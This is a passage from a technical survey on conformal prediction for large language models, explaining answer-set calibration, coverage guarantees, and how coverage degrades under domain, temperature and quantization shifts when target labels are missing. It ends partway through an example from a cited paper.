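# Uncertainty quantification for large language models when prompts come from a new domain without labels

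## Answer sets and how they are calibrated

A large language model is a program that has learned from text to predict which words come next. People give it an input, called a prompt, and get back an answer, a summary or a report. Wrong output usually reads as fluently as right output. Uncertainty quantification is the attempt to estimate how likely each output is to be wrong.

The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, but taken at face value these probabilities are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies that found models overconfident even when wrong, and others that found the problem worse after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The probabilities therefore need calibration, which means comparing them with answers already known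 to be correct, called labels. The labelled prompts set aside for this comparison form the calibration set.

Calibration can produce an answer set, which is a set of candidate answers with a stated probability that at least one is correct. Coverage is the share of prompts whose answer set contains a correct answer. The user chooses a tolerable failure rate, called the miscoverage level α, and the coverage target is 1 − α. With α = 0.1, at least nine in ten prompts should get a set that contains a correct answer. Larger sets indicate more uncertainty. A set of one is about as useful as a plain answer, while a set of every option is useless, even though it always contains a correct answer.

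The labelled prompts come from one field, the source domain, but the user may need answers in another, the target domain. For example, a hospital might have thousands of exam questions with official answers, and a log of its own doctors' questions that nobody has answered reliably. It is difficult to keep the stated coverage on the doctors' questions when only the exam questions have labels. Most attempts to do so start from split conformal prediction, which was designed for a single domain.

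### From labelled prompts to a threshold

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, credit the mathematical framework to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues and the split version to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The steps are short:

1. Collect n labelled prompts that played no part in training the model or designing the score.
2. Fix a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse a candidate answer fits the model's output for the prompt. A common choice is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the candidate.
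3. Compute the score of the correct answer for each calibration prompt, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold (the brackets mean "round up"). If that rank is larger than n, set the threshold to infinity.
5. For a new prompt, score every candidate answer and return those with scores no larger than the threshold.

Suppose α = 0.2 and the correct answers to nine calibration prompts have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90. The rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.60. With the score 1 − p, a candidate therefore enters the answer set if its probability is at least 0.40. Now a new question arrives with four possible answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Their scores are 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, so the set contains one answer. Other values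 of α give the same question quite different sets:

| α | Rank | Threshold | Lowest probability admitted | Answers in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 10 | infinite | none | 4 |

With nine labelled prompts, the procedure can guarantee a failure rate below 1/10 only by returning every possible answer. The empty set in the top row is also expected. It counts as a miss, and α = 0.4 allows the procedure to miss up to 40% of the time.

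Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage holds for any score function and any model, however poor. They still call the score the most important choice in practice, because a bad one leads to large or uninformative sets. Their textbook version of the score, −p, gives the same sets as 1 − p, because adding 1 to every score also raises the threshold by 1.

One weakness of 1 − p is that it applies the same probability cut-off to every prompt. If the model spreads its probability as 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, no candidate reaches 0.40, and the user gets an empty set when several answers would have been appropriate. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes adaptive prediction sets, which use a cumulative score instead. The method ranks the candidates from most to least probable and scores each one by adding its probability to those of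 the candidates ranked above it. (The full version counts only a random fraction of the candidate's own probability, which makes coverage exact.) The spread-out question then has scores of 0.30, 0.58, 0.80 and 1.00, against 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00 for the earlier question. This score needs its own calibrated threshold. If that threshold were 0.85, the spread-out question would get three answers and the earlier one two.

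### Why the threshold gives coverage

The proof assumes that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, such as a random split of a question bank.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out the standard argument in a few lines. Put the score of the new prompt's correct answer, which nobody knows yet, alongside the n calibration scores. Under exchangeability it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted order. Write k for the rank in step 4. The unknown score is at or below the threshold exactly when it takes one of the lowest k places, and the probability of that is k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this is at least 1 − α. A score at or below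 the threshold means that the correct answer is in the set, and the proof is complete. In the nine-score example the probability is 8/10. (Ties can only push coverage up.)

Rounding up adds less than one place, so without ties coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With a thousand calibration prompts, the upper and lower bounds are about 0.1 percentage points apart. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, prove both bounds for a version that filters the text of a response.

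The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over prompts, not necessarily for the particular prompt a user has typed. If history and chemistry questions are equally common, a procedure that covers 95% of the history questions and 65% of the chemistry questions meets an 80% target despite falling short on chemistry. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which standard claim filtering, calibrated jointly on prompts about inventions and landmarks, met its target overall but not within each category. Better scores can narrow such gaps, but closing them for every input is impossible without further assumptions. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs of this impossibility for arbitrary continuous distributions.

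The average is also over possible calibration sets, but a user draws only one and uses the threshold it gives. Mohri and Hashimoto split 50 labelled prompts in half at random 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and measuring on the other. The share of correct responses averaged close to the target, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. Some of that spread must come from measuring on only 25 prompts, and the rest comes from chance variation in the threshold.

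### Options, sampled answers and filtered responses

Step 5 requires a score for every candidate answer. This is easy for multiple-choice questions but impossible for free text, where the candidates are all possible strings of words. The applications to language models differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

The procedure applies to multiple-choice questions without changes. The label is the correct option, the score comes from the model's probabilities for the options, and the answer set is a list of options such as {A, C}. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) note in *ConU* that the first adaptations of conformal prediction to language generation were for multiple-choice questions, and that the fixed list of options limits their use.

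For free text, Quach and colleagues build the set by sampling answers from the model. The procedure adds each answer to the set unless its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to an earlier answer. Sampling stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 attempts in their experiments. The three cut-offs, for quality, similarity and stopping, must be calibrated together, so a single sorted list of scores is not enough. For each combination of cut-offs on a grid, the method counts the calibration prompts whose set contains no acceptable answer and computes how probable so few failures would be if the true failure rate were α. Combinations that pass this test, after a correction for testing many, are safe to use, and the method picks the one with the smallest sets and fewest wasted samples. If none passes, the method abstains.

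The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage is at least 1 − α. This addresses the unlucky-threshold problem but adds a second tolerance, δ, which was 0.05 in the experiments.

A single correct string no longer works as a label here, because many wordings are acceptable. Quach and colleagues use what they call an admission function, a check that accepts or rejects any answer to a given prompt:

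- For trivia questions, the answer had to match a reference exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation.
- For chest X-ray reports, an automatic labeller had to find the same values for 14 conditions in the generated report and in the radiologist's.
- For news summaries, a measure of word overlap with a human summary had to reach 0.35.

Average failure rates stayed within the target on all three tasks. But whether an answer set counts as covered depends on the check used to judge its answers. A summary can share many words with the reference and still contain a false sentence, so the news result guarantees only overlap with the reference, not accuracy. Quach and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the check is stricter than real acceptability, but a laxer check doesn't ensure this.

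Their quality score is the model's probability for the whole answer, adjusted for length, and the confidence of a set is the highest or the summed quality of its members. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on these scores gave sets that were, averaged over a range of targets, less than half the size of those from a rule that only counted samples. ConU uses only the generated text, so it also works with the many commercial models that do not expose token probabilities. It samples several answers to the same prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and gives an answer a low nonconformity score if its group is large and other large groups are close to it in meaning. Each calibration prompt gets the score of the correct sampled answer most similar to the reference answer. An answer counts as correct if its similarity to the reference, measured with a separate language model, is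 at least 0.7. The threshold is then computed using steps 3 and 4 unchanged.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, ConU, which doesn't use token probabilities, separated right from wrong answers better on average than four uncertainty scores that do. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ConU averaged 0.753 on conversational questions and 0.674 on medical entrance questions across five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The best of the four other scores reached 0.747 and 0.620. With α = 0.1, across seven models and four datasets, coverage ranged from 90.2% to 100% and average set size from 1.03 to 4.28 answers.

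Those figures depend on ConU's assumption that at least one of the sampled answers to a prompt is correct (the coverage tests sampled ten per question). ConU requires the same of every calibration prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that if all N calibration prompts meet this requirement, a new prompt fails it with probability at most 1/(N+1). That follows only if the calibration prompts were not selected for meeting it. If someone discards the prompts that the model could not answer, the remaining ones are no longer exchangeable with what users will ask. This matters a good deal on hard questions. For example, one of the tested models got only 38% of the medical board questions right with its single most likely answer.

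Mohri and Hashimoto return a single response with the doubtful claims removed. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. The procedure deletes claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into readable text. The final response implicitly defines an answer set, which contains every statement that implies the response. For example, the set for "Born in Kentucky" includes every statement that gives a town in Kentucky as the birthplace. A vaguer response corresponds to a larger set, and the response is correct exactly when the reference answer is in its set.

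The labels are judgements on individual claims, which Mohri and Hashimoto made by hand for 50 prompts from each of three datasets after finding extensive errors in earlier annotations by crowd workers. They counted factual and subjective claims as correct, and false and unverifiable ones as incorrect. A prompt's nonconformity score is the lowest cut-off such that all claims kept at that cut-off, and at every higher one, are correct. For example, a response might contain three claims that recur in 5, 3 and 1 of five fresh samples, where only the claim with 3 is false. The cut-off must be above 3 to remove the false claim, which also removes the true claim with 1. This recurrence count was their best practical confidence score, and they used GPT-4's own stated confidence to break ties. Neither measure needs token probabilities.

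On biographies, about 25% of the original responses were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, filtering gained about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims, while on mathematics problems it removed a tenth for a similar gain. An empty response counts as correct here, and for one athlete's biography the filtered output was just a recommendation to use a search engine. Readers therefore need to consider the guarantee together with the share of claims kept, much as they need to consider coverage together with set size. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), a more recent proposal, calibrates a family of distributions from which the output is drawn, instead of filtering a finished response.

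### Labels in one domain, prompts in another

All of these procedures assume that calibration prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Quach and colleagues list this as their first assumption and note that it excludes shifts between calibration and testing. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the guarantee may not hold if the input distribution changes drastically.

The problem without target labels can now be put exactly. The user has n labelled prompts (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) from a source distribution P, and m prompts without answers from a target distribution Q. The task is to construct answer sets C(X) such that

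Pr(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α for a new pair (X, Y) from Q.

The model can still answer target prompts, and the user can score every candidate answer. However, the user cannot carry out step 3, because nobody has marked which candidate is correct. The user still has a threshold from the source domain, but the rank argument no longer justifies it once P and Q differ.

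## Why coverage fails when prompts come from a new domain

A threshold from the source domain can still work in the target domain. Write q for the threshold and S for the nonconformity score of the correct answer to a new prompt (or the lowest such score, if several answers are correct). The answer set contains a correct answer exactly when S is at most q, so for a fixed threshold

coverage in the target domain = Pr(S ≤ q), with the prompt and its answer drawn from Q.

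Coverage in the new domain depends only on how often correct answers score above the threshold. Unfamiliar topics, longer questions and new vocabulary reduce coverage only if they make this happen more often. The scores of wrong answers affect the size of the sets, but not how often the sets contain a correct answer.

The same change of domain can leave coverage unchanged at one target and greatly reduce it at another. In the nine-score example, α = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.60. Suppose the five correct answers that scored between 0.05 and 0.30 all score 0.50 in the new domain. The model now gives these answers much lower probabilities, but coverage stays the same because 0.50 is still below 0.60. With α = 0.4, the threshold would be 0.40, so all five would score above it and no longer be covered.

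### New prompts and new answers

Under covariate shift, the distribution of prompts (the covariates, or inputs) changes, but the distribution of correct answers given a prompt does not. A typical case is a move to a harder subject, such as calibrating on high school biology and then using the model for professional medical exams. A given question has the same correct answer in both settings, but the model more often gives the correct answer a low probability on the medical exams.

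Under conditional shift, the distribution of correct answers given a prompt changes. Suppose the threshold is calibrated with British labels, and Americans then ask, "At what age can people legally buy alcohol?" If the model gives "18" a probability of 0.75 and "21" a probability of 0.20, their scores (one minus the probability) are 0.25 and 0.80. With a threshold of 0.60, the answer set is {18}, which is right in Britain and wrong in the United States. The prompt, the model's output and the answer set are the same in both countries. Correct answers can also change over time. The European Union had 28 member states until January 2020 and has had 27 since, so labels collected in 2019 would now count the wrong answer as correct.

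The kind of shift depends on what the prompt includes. If the application adds the user's country to every prompt, the British and American questions become two different prompts with one correct answer each, and the move from Britain to America is only a covariate shift. A new domain often brings both kinds of shift. The hospital doctors' questions probably cover different topics from the exam questions, which is covariate shift. The hospital's treatment guidelines may also differ from those the exam is based on, in which case the exam's official answer to a question is not the one the hospital's doctors need.

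### The mix of easy and hard prompts

Covariate shift can reduce coverage even when the model does no worse on any single question. Suppose that, at the source threshold, answer sets contain a correct answer for 95% of easy prompts and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of the source prompts are easy, coverage is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

If only 20% of the target prompts are easy, it is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

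The failure rate has risen from 10% to 25%, though no answer has changed. Each percentage point of prompts that moves from easy to hard lowers coverage by a quarter of a point. If only the mix changes, coverage stays between 70% and 95%.

The only assumption in the example is that the threshold covers some groups better than others, as happened when claim filtering was calibrated jointly on inventions and landmarks. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* found the same problem with two categories of multiple-choice questions. These gaps don't lower average coverage while the mix of groups stays fixed, but the mix can change as users ask about different topics.

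Averaging over many mixes of groups can hide failures on individual mixes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested the detection of false model output under various mixes. Standard calibration roughly met its target for recall, the share of relevant cases that a detector catches, but its results had a larger standard deviation than those of a method that adapts to the mix. A user has only one mix at a time, so recall on that mix can miss the target even when the average is close to it.

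By the same arithmetic, coverage is higher than requested when the target domain is easier. If every target prompt in the example were easy, coverage would be 95% instead of 90%. The answer sets would then be larger than necessary, or a procedure that filters claims would delete more true claims than necessary.

Conditional shift can also make a procedure too cautious. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model to judge which of two responses is better, and accepts a judgement only if the model's uncertainty is below a calibrated threshold. The aim is an error rate of at most 10% among accepted judgements. In one experiment, random flips made some of the calibration labels wrong, while the test labels stayed clean. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the benchmark MT-Bench, the results were as follows:

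| Calibration labels flipped | Error rate among accepted judgements | Judgements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 50.6% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 46.7% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 13.7% |
| 15% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The wrong labels made the judge look less reliable than it was, so the threshold became stricter until it accepted nothing. The error rate never exceeded the target, but by the last row the procedure was useless. Labels that overstate the model's accuracy would loosen the threshold instead.

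### A bound on the loss

Working out how much a shift can reduce coverage requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. In the easy/hard example, the event "the prompt is easy" has probability 0.8 in the source domain and 0.2 in the target domain. No other event has a larger difference in probability, so the distance between the two prompt distributions is 0.6.

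For a fixed threshold q, the probability that the correct answer's score is at most q can change by at most the total variation distance between the source and target distributions of correct answers' scores. If that distance is d, coverage with a 90% target can fall to 90% minus d, but no lower. This argument assumes that the calibration examples all come from one distribution and are independent of the new prompt.

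Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that needs neither assumption. It works by swapping examples:

1. Line up the n calibration examples, followed by the new prompt with its correct answer. Call this sequence Z, and write R(Z) for the list of its n + 1 scores.
2. Swap the new example with the i-th calibration example. Call the new sequence Zⁱ and its list of scores R(Zⁱ).
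3. Take the total variation distance between the distributions of R(Z) and R(Zⁱ).
4. Repeat this for every calibration example and add up the distances, multiplying each by a weight.

The result is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

The user fixes each wᵢ between 0 and 1 in advance, with higher values for calibration examples that are more likely to resemble the new one. The procedure uses a weighted quantile of the scores as its threshold. In ordinary split conformal prediction every wᵢ is 1, so the loss is at most the sum of the distances divided by n + 1. If the examples are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the distribution of the scores, so every distance is zero and the original guarantee holds. Low weights on dissimilar examples reduce the possible loss, but they also leave fewer examples to set the threshold. If all weights are zero,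 the bound on the loss is zero because the answer set contains every possible answer.

The bound is much tighter when it compares scores instead of whole examples. If the examples are independent, Barber and colleagues show that each swap distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distribution of a calibration example and that of the new one. In the easy/hard example, comparing prompts and answers gives d = 0.6, so coverage could fall by as much as 84 percentage points, and the guarantee drops from 90% to 6%. Comparing only the scores could give a d as low as 0.15, which guarantees about 62% coverage. Actual coverage is 75%. The bound is tighter for scores because prompts can change in many ways that don't affect the model's errors, and comparing only the scores leaves those changes out.

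Barber and colleagues also prove an upper bound on coverage when no scores are tied. It uses the same sum of distances plus a small term for the finite number of examples. A small sum therefore rules out large errors in either direction, but Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, nobody can determine in advance whether to expect too little coverage or too much.

Barber and colleagues measured how much coverage standard conformal prediction loses when data are not exchangeable. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, the method covered 85.2% of outcomes against a target of 90%. After they shuffled the same data at random, which made the examples exchangeable and changed nothing else, it covered 89.9%.

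A user without target labels cannot run this kind of control. They also cannot compute the bound, because the list R(Z) includes the score of the correct answer to the target prompt. For the alcohol question, the candidates score 0.25 and 0.80 in both countries, and the missing entry is 0.25 in Britain and 0.80 in the United States. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that the distance cannot be estimated in practice because the correct answers for the test data are unavailable. A user with enough target labels to estimate the distance well could usually calibrate on those labels directly and would have little need for the bound.

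### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

Researchers can measure the loss of coverage by hiding labels they already have. In an early example, *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), Kumar, Lu and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. Each option's score was 1 − p, where p is the option's probability averaged over ten versions of the prompt. They calibrated on half of the questions in a subject, tested on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Then they applied the threshold from one subject to another and measured coverage there.

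With a 90% target, coverage stayed close to 90% when the threshold was set and tested on the same subject. A threshold from high school computer science gave only about 83% coverage on business ethics. Coverage stayed closer to 90% when a threshold was moved between clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology. Kumar and colleagues describe these subjects as similar in both domain and accuracy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a related topic from that of similar difficulty, though only similar difficulty is needed for the threshold to carry over.

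The answer sets behind this seven-point loss were so large that coverage could not drop much. With a 90% target, the sets for high school computer science contained 3.2 of the four options on average. Sets of that size chosen at random would contain the correct option 80% of the time. Coverage can drop further when a model returns smaller sets and its threshold is wrong.

The figure is also uncertain. Some subjects left only about 50 questions for testing, which gives measured coverage a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Repeated splits reuse the same questions, so they remove only part of this uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues also picked the pair as an illustration from 240 possible combinations. The prompt wording changed with the subject too, since each prompt described the model as an expert in that subject and included an example question from it. The experiment shows that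 subject swaps can cause under-coverage, but 83% is not a good estimate of how much to expect. Lin and colleagues have since tested 272 pairs of subjects.

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested a new score by running subject swaps with newer models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options, and sampled 50 answers to each question. The score combines how often an answer recurs with how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer at each internal layer. They report a better trade-off between coverage and set size than with scores based on the output alone, most clearly when the subject changed. If the scores of correct answers are more stable across subjects, the old threshold will fit better. But they state that their score does not restore the formal guarantee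 when the domain changes.

Whatever the threshold, the answer set cannot contain a correct answer if the model never sampled one. Wang and colleagues keep calibration prompts for which this happens and give them an infinite nonconformity score. If there are m such prompts among N, the guarantee is meaningful only for α of at least m/(N+1). With 12 among 99, for example, α must be at least 0.12, which rules out a 90% coverage target.

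The limit on coverage can be lower in the target domain than in the source domain. Suppose the model samples at least one correct answer for 95% of source prompts but only 80% of target prompts. Coverage in the target domain then cannot exceed 80%, even if the user returns every sampled answer.

### Changing the model's settings and keeping the prompts

Coverage can also collapse when the domain stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the prompts, correct answers and trained models fixed and changed only quantization and temperature. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature controls how strongly the model concentrates probability on its most likely options.

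The effect of temperature is easier to work out by hand. Take the question from the first worked example, whose four options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 at temperature 1. A threshold of 0.90 calibrated at this temperature admits options with a probability of at least 0.10, so the set contains the first three. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives roughly 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. The third option now drops out, and if it is the correct one, the set no longer contains the answer. At temperature 2 the probabilities are about 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12, so the same threshold admits all four options and leads to over-coverage.

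The study covered eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four benchmarks with fixed lists of answers. Three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) and four temperatures (0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0) gave 12 configurations. In the main experiment Doula and Mühlhäuser tested the models at 4 bits and temperature 0.5, with a 90% target and the score 1 − p. They calibrated with the same configuration, with each of the 11 others, and with a pool of all 12. Average coverage over the eight models was:

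| Benchmark | Same configuration | Other configurations, average | Other configurations, worst | Pool of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 68.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, MobileActions, average coverage was within a few points of the target, although the worst configuration left six of the eight models below it. Coverage also differed widely between models. On DBpedia-14, a text classification task, average coverage with mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another, so the same kind of mismatch caused under-coverage in one model and over-coverage in the other.

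These results come from an unfavourable extreme of the tested settings, since 0.5 was the lowest temperature. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the models at 4 bits and averaged over all four deployment temperatures, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 84.2% on average and 71.9% at worst. They conclude that quantization and temperature can each cause the problem on its own, but the evidence for quantization is weaker. The test meant to isolate quantization held the deployment temperature at 0.5, while 9 of the 11 calibration configurations in the mismatched average, by their definition, had a different temperature.

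The study isolates the step from a prompt to the model's probabilities. In the formula at the start of this section, the distribution of S changed while the distribution of prompts and correct answers did not. Neither covariate shift nor conditional shift therefore caused the losses, and their size does not indicate how much coverage would be lost on a new subject. But they show that the guarantee depends on the whole scoring procedure, including its settings. If those settings change during a move to a new domain, part of the measured loss may have nothing to do with the domain.

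A user who knows the new settings can also remedy this problem with the old labels, by rerunning the model on the source prompts with those settings and computing a new threshold. The "same configuration" column shows the result. This remedy doesn't work for a change of domain, because rerunning the model on the source prompts only reproduces the source threshold.

### Free-text answers

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studied claim filtering in free text from models that receive reference passages along with the question (retrieval-augmented generation). In one test, small open models such as Qwen3-4B wrote responses on biographies, mathematics problems and questions from Google searches. The filter's threshold came from either 50 of the same model's responses or the 50 GPT-4 responses that Mohri and Hashimoto had annotated.

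With the GPT-4 examples, the factuality of the filtered responses could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on mathematics. Some scoring methods that check whether the reference passages support a claim maintained factuality with Qwen3-4B, but they kept far fewer of the true claims. They also behaved differently when Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-360M wrote and scored the responses. As in the temperature experiments, the main change here was the model rather than the subject of the prompts, and a threshold fitted to one model's mistakes may not suit another's.

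In a second test, the experimenters made the test responses themselves worse by replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of their true claims with plausible false ones written by another model, GPT-5-nano. They kept only the false claims that GPT-5-nano, when prompted, rated as ones it might have made itself. Factuality fell sharply as the share of false claims rose. Adding false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but only if their share was large enough. With 25% false claims in the test responses and 10% in the calibration set, factuality was still far below the target. When the shares matched, factuality met the target, but many more responses were empty. To choose the right share for a real target domain, the user would need to know how often the model is wrong there.

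## What unlabelled prompts can and cannot reveal

The most direct way to learn how often a model is wrong in a new domain is to have experts check its answers. Prompts are usually plentiful because users produce them by using the system, but correct answers are much harder to get.

### Why target labels are scarce

Expert labels are cheapest when the expert only has to review a short, finished item. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a benchmark of Korean legal questions, each legal expert reviewed 80 items in an estimated 2.5 hours for about $75. GPT-4o had helped write the questions and answers, so the experts only evaluated or revised them. Judging a model's answer from scratch takes longer. For *ExpertQA* (2023), which covers many professional fields, experts spent almost 14 minutes on each question-answer pair.

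When several answers are acceptable, medical experts often write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain or avoid. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months on 3,108 accepted rubrics. That is an average of 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour.

A rubric written for one country may not suit another. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 consultations from HealthBench, an international benchmark of health conversations, to Japanese medicine. A language model drafted the changes, but the plan still allowed an hour of physicians' time per case, with 30 minutes for revising the draft and 15 for each of two reviewers. Translation alone would have taken less time, but it left in foreign emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines. Of the criteria that the adaptation modified,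 17.7% gave a different verdict from the translated version, compared with 7.3% when the same grading was repeated. Some of the old labels were therefore wrong in the new country, a measured case of conditional shift.

Long answers need checking claim by claim. Checking one short biography by hand cost $4 for *FActScore* (2023). Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three annotators check every claim in answers about rumours on Japanese social media. The average answer contained 11.3 claims and each claim cost about $7.50 to check, or about $85 per answer. The evidence was not enough to decide 29% of the claims. The labels can also become outdated, since the answers to 46% of the questions may change over time.

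Even expensive labels can be wrong. *DeepFact* (2026) tested experts with PhD-level knowledge on claims from long research reports in their own specialties. On claims with known answers, they were right only 60.8% of the time. The physicians in Hisada and colleagues' study agreed on 75.6% of judgements about whether a response met a criterion.

Users could supply labels, but few do. In a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Other feedback comes late, as when a doctor learns only weeks later whether a suggested diagnosis was right. In a hospital, privacy rules may keep outside experts from reading the prompts.

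### Identical prompts, different coverage

Unlabelled prompts are much cheaper to collect than labels, but even a very large number of them cannot replace labels. For example, suppose that doctors at two hospitals ask exactly the same questions, each about a choice between two treatments, but the hospitals follow different guidelines. The model's first choice is right for 95% of questions at one hospital and 60% at the other, and nothing in the prompts or the model's output indicates which questions it gets wrong.

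A user who has only the prompts cannot tell which hospital they come from, so any rule for building answer sets must work at both. Let r be the share of questions for which the rule returns both treatments. For the rest, the best it can do is return the first choice. Coverage of 90% at the second hospital requires

r + (1 − r) × 0.6 ≥ 0.9, so r ≥ 0.75.

The rule must return both treatments for at least three quarters of the questions. The second treatment is unnecessary at the first hospital, where the first choice alone would already give 95% coverage, yet doctors there get an average of 1.75 answers. A million more questions would not help, because both hospitals would produce the same ones. A system that gave only single answers and had to keep their error rate to 10% would have to decline every question at both hospitals.

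Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a user knows the source distribution of inputs and labels perfectly, as well as the target distribution of inputs. Without assumptions about the classifier, the user can determine its accuracy in the target domain only if their assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible distribution of labels given the inputs.

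They also show that two standard assumptions, covariate shift and label shift, can fit the same unlabelled data and lead to different conclusions. Under label shift, the mix of correct answers changes but the distribution of prompts that go with each answer stays the same. Their example uses overlapping bell curves, but a simpler example with counts also works. Suppose a model reads patients' messages and answers "flu" if a message mentions fever and "not flu" otherwise. In the source domain, 60 of 100 messages mention fever. In the target domain, 80 of 100 do.

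| Messages | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, flu | 36 | 72 | 48 |
| Fever, not flu | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| No fever, flu | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| No fever, not flu | 36 | 12 | 18 |
| Model correct | 72 | 84 | 66 |

Label shift would be plausible during a flu epidemic. More patients have flu, but 90% of those with flu and 40% of the others still mention fever. Covariate shift would be plausible if the clinic had started asking people with fever to write in. More messages mention fever, but 60% of those still come from patients with flu. The user sees 80 messages that mention fever in both cases, but the model has become more accurate under label shift and less accurate under covariate shift.

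Unlabelled data can still be useful in practice. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence cut-off so that the share of source examples above it equals the model's accuracy in the source domain. They then estimate target accuracy as the share of target examples above the same cut-off. For example, if the model is right on 80% of source examples and 80% of them have a confidence above 0.7, the cut-off is 0.7. If 65% of target examples are above it, the estimate is 65%. Across a range of mostly image benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But the method would give the same estimate for both hospitals, so it would be at least 17.5 percentage points off at one of them. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any other, must fail on some shifts.

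### Coverage within each class

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks with a fixed list of K classes, such as sorting customer messages by type of complaint. Its coverage requirement is stricter than the usual one. For every class, the answer set must include that class at least 1 − α of the time among examples that truly belong to it. Each class therefore has its own threshold.

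The user in their model knows both the full source distribution of inputs and labels and the full target distribution of inputs. The score function is fixed. Only the distribution of correct labels given the target inputs is unknown, and it can be anything. Any failure must then come from the missing target labels, since the user has unlimited data of every other kind.

Their Proposition 2 compares two possible target domains with identical inputs:

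1. Choose a class c and two separate groups of inputs, A and B. Take the threshold that would admit c for a share 1 − α of group B. Every input in A must give c a higher score than this threshold.
2. In the first domain, c is the correct class for a small, randomly chosen share of B and for nothing in A. The threshold from step 1 is then sufficient.
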